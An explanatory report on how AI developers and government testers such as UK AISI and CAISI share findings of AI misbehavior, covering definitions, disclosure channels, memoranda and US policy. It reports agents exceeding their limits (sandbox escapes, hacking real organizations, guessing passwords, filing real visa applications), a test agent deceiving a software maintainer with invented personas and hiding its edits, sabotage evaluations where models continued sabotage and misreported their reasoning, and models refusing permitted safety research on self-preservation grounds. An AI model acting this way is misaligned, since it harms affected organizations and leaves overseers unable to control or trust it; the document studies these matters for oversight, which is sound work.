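# Confidential sharing of AI misbehavior findings with governments and rival developers

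## What a misbehavior finding is and who can be told

AI developers share misbehavior findings confidentially when they tell governments, outside testers or competing companies, without publishing the details, that a model did something nobody had told it to do. These developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models now often work as agents, which pursue a goal by running software, browsing websites and sending messages on their own. When an agent meets an obstacle, it sometimes gets around it in a way its operator never allowed. The developer holds the log of what happened, so it has to decide whom to tell.

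A typical case came to light in October 2026. Anthropic had been testing whether its model Claude could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

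### Definitions

A misbehavior finding is evidence that a model acted against its instructions, or against limits its operator had set, without anyone directing it to. The evidence is usually a transcript, which records what the model read, wrote and did in a single run.

US agencies use a narrower term, "control incident", for the more serious cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and CAISI, the AI testing center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. (CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to its name.) The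 document defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures must mark out the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. They can be implicit, so an agent that filed real visa applications could breach Anthropic's measures even without a written rule against it.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. A control incident does not have to harm an outsider. "Significant" is loosely defined, because the agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask each organization to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two companies could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether to record a control incident.

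A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be a run that ended after an agent found a working route out of its test environment but before it used the route.

The agencies also separate control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorized payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, causes a control incident without hacking anything.

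Developers look for several other kinds of trouble in the same round of tests, and it is easy to confuse them with misbehavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, has an example of each:

- **Dangerous capability** is what a model could do if somebody asked. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make chemical or biological weapons, though it finds the threshold hard to judge with confidence. The model need not have done anything wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI developers, uses the term "capabilities of concern" for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and includes model autonomy among them.
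- **Misuse** starts with a person who wants the harm. When testers gave Opus 5 malicious hacking requests through Anthropic's coding tool, it refused 89 percent of them.
- **A security flaw** lets an attacker take over. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. On one benchmark, an attacker with fifteen tries had a 2 percent chance of success against Opus 5.
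- **Misbehavior** needs neither a malicious user nor an attacker. An early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during internal use, guessed passwords.

Official categories are sometimes broader than these. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) puts attacks on AI systems in one category and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions in another. The narrower categories are worth keeping for confidential sharing, because a company that warns its rivals about a new attack is describing someone else's wrongdoing, while a misbehavior finding is about its own product.

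### From the test log to an outside recipient

Most findings begin as a few lines in a log that no human has read. Anthropic ran the best-documented search for them in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own old tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

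That first search used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

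The January case went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because Anthropic was preparing files for an outsider. The method also affected what was found, since a scan for web addresses will catch an agent that strayed onto the internet but will do little to catch one that misled its user about a failed task.

People could disagree about whether all four cases count as misbehavior. They happened in hacking exercises where the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the cases to that misconfiguration, not to any model deciding to break out. The US agencies' definition suggests that the cases do count, since their examples of control incidents include agents exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced. But someone had asked these models to attack something,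 so "uninstructed" doesn't quite describe what they did.

After the automated scans, human reviewers read a much smaller number of transcripts. For Opus 5, Anthropic had experts read hundreds. It generated tens of thousands more in targeted tests, and software screened 15 percent of the transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Findings that the reviewers judge serious go to the managers who decide on release and disclosure. Outsiders have little say at this point. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

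If the company decides to tell someone, the people whose systems the model touched have the most immediate need to know. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October post that covered the mistaken form submissions, shows how a company can share one set of findings in several versions. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The public version omitted the organizations' names and gave less detail about each case, partly because the organizations had asked for this and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

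Government testers are another possible recipient. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can get access to a model before its public release, so they may see the misbehavior first and tell the developer. UK AISI published its own report of unsanctioned behavior by agents during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Regulators receive what the law requires and sometimes more; GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face breach. Rivals can learn of a finding through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft plan for an incident-report exchange among developers, cloud providers and researchers, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers".

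An outside tester may examine a model without looking for misbehavior. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and studied how much the model might speed up AI research. In its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, METR expressly makes no assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

The public learns of misbehavior findings mainly from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and results. In the Opus 5 card, which runs to more than 190 pages, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), and Anthropic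 judged that the model was trying to finish its user's task and had no goal of its own. The newest cards cover similar topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a November card that has sections on pilot use, sandbox escapes and UK AISI's tests.

The card is the baseline for judging a confidential channel, since a government or rival that receives only what the card contains at most learns it sooner. Cards appear at release, so they miss whatever the developer discovers later, and a model that never leaves the company may not get one. One of the models in Anthropic's July incidents was an internal research model of this kind. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on unreleased models and a section on the scope of redactions, since the published text is not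 complete.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes "sharing" from "reporting", terms that people in the field often use interchangeably. It adds a third category, incident response, which is the work of containing and recovering from an event.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
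|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways, among companies, researchers and governments | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping an authority aware and able to oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |

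Information sharing is mostly voluntary and depends on trust. A company might brief an official on early test results without any particular event prompting it. Incident reporting starts when an event meets set criteria, and a law or agreement usually requires the company to file a report. The visa applications show how the categories overlap. Telling the State Department so that it could deal with the applications counts as response. Briefing the White House is closest to reporting, but there was no settled procedure for it. Hoefer describes a new White House task force that only began to design one later that month.

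The distinction affects near-misses, most of which the Frontier Model Forum would leave to voluntary sharing, along with other low-severity events. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that companies would share less if taking part in a discussion could trigger a legal obligation. Both worries are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would bear the duty. Under their scheme, outsiders would learn of the most common kind of event only when a company chose to tell them. The Forum also points out that setting up a way to receive reports does not give any government the staff or procedures to act on them.

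### Scale and selection

Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Agents had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, set up message boards and escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). Many of the episodes had not become public.

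The figure comes from unnamed sources. It mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real-world events with exercises in which testers were trying to provoke bad behavior. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Mills also cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments, with tasks the model could solve only by leaving the sandbox. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the model does this in ordinary work. In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

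Even a low rate of misbehavior produces many episodes, because companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs a new model 300,000 times, and it misbehaves in 1 percent of the runs, or 3,000 times. Automated scans catch 80 percent of these episodes, or 2,400, and nobody learns of the other 600. Experts have time to read 300 of the flagged transcripts. The company then briefs a government agency on ten cases, one for every 300 that occurred.

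The agency's impression of the model depends on which ten cases the company picks. If it picks the most severe, the model looks alarming. If it picks the ten that its engineers understand best and have already fixed, the same model looks well under control. To tell these selections apart, the agency would also need to know the number of runs, what the company counted as misbehavior and how it chose the cases. Anthropic's disclosures show how much a cut-off matters. Its September account covered four break-ins and ruled out any others of similar or worse severity. The visa applications, which Anthropic considers much less severe, became public a month later.

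Assessing a confidential channel therefore starts with which findings it carries, in how much detail, and whether the recipient learns anything about the ones left out. The oversight that follows also matters. Some recipients can demand further logs, delay a release or impose a fine, while others can only read what the company sends. Secrecy may make a company more frank or protect a victim whose systems are still vulnerable, but it may also keep a pattern of failures from everyone who could object to it. Legal duties to report have not resolved these questions so far. GovAI points out that several jurisdictions already had such duties in 2026, yet the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies, and the firms those companies' agents had breached.

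## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute before release

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The institute, which works inside a government department, announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. In December 2025 it reported that it had studied more than 30 advanced systems.

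### A tester without legal powers

UK AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release, even if it thinks the model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it relies on developers' goodwill, and this way of working has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on November 18, 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the government assess a model's safety differently.

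The arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the AI Security Institute this access. But by the end of that year, the institute and its US counterpart had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

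The law may change. In mid-October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The proposal came days after a wider package of measures, which included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). A month later the MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models, and of the power to restrict or halt their deployment, among ten gaps in the UK's framework. A power to inspect would only partly fill these gaps, because inspectors would also need a way to delay a release if they found something alarming.

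### What developers have signed

Three developers have signed public memoranda of understanding with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department at the time. All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, the two sides agree to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is worded more loosely and says cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information with UK AISI. OpenAI describes its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" such steps. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, goes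 furthest. Google DeepMind agrees that for 36 months it will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange more information about emerging security risks. The text does not define "priority" or require access before release.

None of the three memoranda sets terms on the confidentiality of test results, who may publish them, or telling UK AISI about misbehavior that a developer found by itself. The Google DeepMind memorandum has rules on data, but they concern privacy law. All three leave room for separate binding agreements, which probably contain any written confidentiality terms.

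In April 2026, ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* described deals with "OpenAI, Anthropic and others" to evaluate their models. Microsoft joined in May. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions collaborative work to test its most advanced models, while AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* focuses on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind has a separate research memorandum with the institute. According to AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data, joint publications and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. This monitoring is directly relevant to misbehavior because a model's intention to break a rule often first appears in its reasoning.

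### One test from request to publication

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the autumn of 2025. The test is one of the few that an outsider can follow through most of its stages.

No law requires a developer to send the AI Security Institute a model at any particular point, so testing starts when the developer agrees to it. The institute tested Opus 4.5 as part of what it calls an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic.

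Anthropic gave the testers a saved version of the model from before its release. They could read its full chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. They had no such access to OpenAI's GPT-5, which they tested in the same study. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but Souly and colleagues warn that they saw much less of its text. It may have suspected nothing, or its suspicions may have been in reasoning the testers couldn't read.

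The memoranda set no minimum number of days for a test. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which gives a rough idea of how long a test might last, though METR is a different tester with its own terms. Access can also be incomplete. For one comparison, Souly and colleagues had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because the preview was unavailable.

In hacking tests, developers let UK AISI switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and outputs. This makes sense for measuring ability, since the classifiers would hide what the model can do, but the results then apply to a version the public cannot use.

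UK AISI's results can affect the released model only if the developer gets them before release. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the institute has helped companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say such testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. The public sees little of this exchange while it is happening.

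Developers have acted on reports of weak safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarizes accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025 of working with UK AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. Those cases concern attackers who trick a model into helping them. The case study describes no change that Anthropic made in response to Opus 4.5's behavior.

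UK AISI posted its results on November 26, 2025, two days after Anthropic released the model. Developers may also describe the institute's tests in their system cards, as Anthropic did in its November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers write these cards, so readers who want UK AISI's own wording need the institute to publish separately.

### Tests for sabotage

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that secretly did this work badly could make its successors less safe without the staff noticing. Souly and colleagues looked for such sabotage in the Opus 4.5 snapshot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

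The researchers gave each tested model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. They simulated the company with Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model, here Sonnet 4.5, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's simulations can look fake, for example when the available tools are suspiciously convenient, so the researchers recreated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make theirs more believable.

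They varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the work would alter the tested model or a different one, and whether a simulated user was present. One combination would have the model write training examples to make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself. The model could do the job properly, refuse, or hand over deliberately poor examples as if they were its best work. Only the last would count as sabotage, because a refusal also goes against the instructions but does so openly.

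An AI grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged runs and judged every run they read to be a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation could be valid or that humans should approve any change to a model in use. Sonnet 4.5 also did this outside the simulation. When a staff member asked it to help format text for the study itself, it declined because the research involved deception.

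A clean result is worth less if the model knew it was in a test. Souly and colleagues first counted how often a model raised the possibility unprompted:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 snapshot | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing mentions. Models often raised the idea and then went on to treat the situation as real.

The researchers also asked the models directly to tell simulated sessions from records of UK AISI's everyday use of Claude Code. When the simulated task was an ordinary coding job, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. When the task offered a chance for sabotage, the models did much better, often pointing out how sensitive the situation was. More realistic tools won't fully solve this, because a scenario that tests for sabotage has to involve high stakes,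 which are themselves a clue that the session is simulated.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported a larger round of tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, together with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. As in the earlier round, no model sabotaged research of its own accord, and the two newest models almost never refused.

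A new test gave more concerning results. The researchers had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then presented the unfinished attempt to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none.

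Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. In runs where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview gave the user an account that didn't match its reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These runs were only a small part of the whole test. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference. It also notes that a model may never face this situation in real work, although one model could inherit a half-finished task from another.

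The institute acknowledges limits in both rounds. All four models in the April study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The tests could also miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it, or only after an untested trigger. The scenarios cover a narrow range of tasks, and the earlier study left out other routes to harm, such as poisoned training data. The models did not readily sabotage research in the situations UK AISI set up, but a company would need more evidence to decide whether to trust one of them with its safety research.

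### An unplanned finding

In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, UK AISI discovered the most serious misbehavior it has published. It ran seven models 122 times in all, with access to the open internet and with the developers' classifiers off. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

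Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

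Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the 10 runs, out of 43 in which it took part (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one of 35 (3 percent). The comparison is unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. UK AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent had the correct instructions and overstepped anyway.

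The institute briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day of the discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to reach the users the agent had contacted. It also investigated with Anthropic and OpenAI. It then published an account of the incident in August, along with a plan for METR to review it independently. An independent review is useful because UK AISI was both the operator and the tester, and the incident involved its own decisions about internet access and monitoring.

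### Publication on capability and on misbehavior

On December 1, 2026, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), along with a blog post on how both models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A setup error helped the model somewhat, no security team was defending the network, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

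The report was useful outside the AI companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to it by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now. But OpenAI had already released both models, so the report did not serve as a warning before release.

By a rough count, UK AISI's blog carried five posts on the hacking ability of particular models and five on their misbehavior from November 2025 to early December 2026. Two of the misbehavior posts concern the July incident. In another post, published in July and covering models in general, the institute said it had found cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

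The larger gap is in coverage. By the end of 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 systems, but its blog had only three posts on tests of particular models before release. Seven of the eight models in the two sabotage studies came from Anthropic, and the eighth was GPT-5, whose reasoning the testers could not read. Neither study included a Google model, although Google DeepMind is the only developer whose memorandum includes a promise of priority access. A developer therefore risks more embarrassing findings if it gives testers a fuller view of its models.

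UK AISI's misbehavior studies come with more caveats than Zero Energy partly because they address a harder question. It is clear whether a model has taken over a network, and a successful attack proves the ability even if the model knew it was being tested. Deciding whether a model sabotaged its work takes human judgment about why it did the work badly, and a model that behaved well may have done so because it suspected a test.

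### Effect on releases and control over publication

No misbehavior finding by UK AISI is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release. The closest thing to a visible effect is a drop in refusals between its two studies of sabotage. Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in 2025, while Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview hardly ever refused by April 2026. Anthropic may have acted on the institute's results, it may have noticed the problem itself, or the change may be a by-product of other training.

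OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave different accounts of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, praised the model for "respecting task boundaries". On September 28, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that others rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model may behave well in most work and badly in one kind of situation. OpenAI says it now requires a model to pass the company's own alignment evaluation before staff use it. A poor result from UK AISI does not trigger that evaluation.

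None of the memoranda gives a developer the right to approve or delay a report, so UK AISI appears to decide for itself what to publish. But it depends on developers' goodwill, and a company embarrassed by a report might provide its next model late or not at all. The events of 2026 are somewhat reassuring. UK AISI published its account of Mythos 5 in August and its finding about GPT-6 Astra in September, and neither company visibly cut it off afterward. Anthropic's November card had a section on UK AISI's tests, and by December UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards off. This evidence covers only two companies over a few months, however, and outsiders can't tell whether UK AISI softened or withheld other findings to stay on good terms with developers.

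### Freedom of information and Parliament

Anyone can ask UK AISI for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers government departments, but several exemptions make a useful answer unlikely. Section 41 protects information that others gave the authority in confidence, which would probably cover a developer's internal logs or details of an unreleased model. Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, and section 24 protects national security. For both, officials must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. They need not under section 23, which covers anything that came from the security agencies, including GCHQ, the parent body of the National Cyber Security Centre.

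It is less clear whether section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI's own test results. The section applies only to information obtained from someone else, and a transcript that the institute's staff produced by running a test is arguably their own work. If so, the institute would need another exemption to withhold it, and a requester could challenge its reasoning before the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal. The Act does not apply to developers, so no one can use it to request findings of misbehavior that a company never shared with the government.

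Parliament's select committees can send for witnesses and papers and hear sensitive evidence in private. MPs can also press ministers on how UK AISI handled a particular case, if they know it exists. They have less power over the companies, because firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting and better protection for whistleblowers among the gaps it wants the government to fill. Either would give MPs a way to learn of a finding that neither the developer nor UK AISI had published.

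## US government testing agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, does much the same job as UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The US government has described these agreements only in announcements, whereas the British government published its memoranda with developers. In 2026, CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations of models.

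### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also study how to measure models' capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

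The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and changed its priorities. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US science policy, CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, help companies develop voluntary standards, write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and make voluntary agreements with developers. It kept testing models, though many had expected it to drop safety work in favor of speeding up AI.

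On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI deals were continuing and that they "reflect updated MOUs".

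Neither the companies nor the government has published what changed. The 2024 announcement is about "safety risks", while the 2026 one is about "national security-related capabilities and risks". Misbehavior fits more easily under the first heading than the second. But press releases reflect the politics of the time, so the agreements may have changed less than the announcements did.

CAISI's leadership has also changed. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lasted four days as director in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. This turnover matters because sharing is voluntary, and a company that briefs officials in confidence has to trust them.

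### Known and unpublished terms

The May announcement contains most of what outsiders know about the terms:

- CAISI tests models before release, and can test them again afterward.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.
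- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.
- By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

The figure of 40 is hard to interpret without a breakdown by company, model or subject. It does show that CAISI sees some models the public can't use. This matters because models can misbehave inside a company long before they are released, or even if they never are. As in UK AISI's hacking tests, reduced safeguards also mean the results, including any misbehavior, may not apply to the released version.

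The announcements do not specify a minimum number of days for a test, whether testers can read a model's reasoning, whether a developer can object to publication, or how widely the other agencies may circulate a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every leading developer.

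The most important unknown is whether a company has to pass on misbehavior it found itself. According to NIST, the agreements "support information-sharing", which could mean anything from a developer's full test logs to CAISI's comments on its own results. CAISI's own tests cover only a small part of what a model does before release. The developer has the transcripts from training, internal use and its own safety tests, and nothing public requires it to share them with CAISI.

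### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a second route for government testing. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

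The order leaves testing voluntary. It expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. It also provides for confidentiality, including nondisclosure requirements and limits on how the government may use what it receives.

The order is a narrower channel for misbehavior findings than the 2024 agreements because its threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that often deceived its operators but hacked poorly would not meet it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which means protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The order gives CAISI no named role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

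The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary approach could fail if major developers decline to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about training data and red-teaming results (what testers found when they tried to provoke bad behavior). Companies could disclose misbehavior findings in their answers, but only if an official thinks to ask.

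Outsiders cannot check how the NSA applies the threshold. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no independent party can catch errors when one agency both sets a standard and decides who meets it. Liu proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors, since many have secure facilities and none relies on the developers for funding.

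On August 3 the White House announced that it had finalized the framework for companies, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework could contain a clause on misbehavior that the order lacks. Later in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

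### What CAISI has found

CAISI's published work on American models began with the 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The US and UK institutes published each report a few weeks after the model came out. Both reports covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the one on Claude also covered safeguards, but neither had a section on misbehavior. The US institute found that o1 solved 45 percent of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models it tried.

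In 2025 CAISI privately told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day. CAISI and UK AISI also found ways around Anthropic's safeguards against dangerous requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of those safeguards as a result. Both companies made this work public in September 2025.

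Confidential reporting worked well in these cases. CAISI found a problem, the developer fixed it, and the finding could then be published with little risk. But these cases all involved attackers, and the same process may not work for misbehavior by the model itself. A developer can close a particular security hole in a day, but if a model tends to overstep its limits, the developer may need to retrain it and may not know whether the retraining worked. There is then no obvious point at which the finding no longer needs to be secret.

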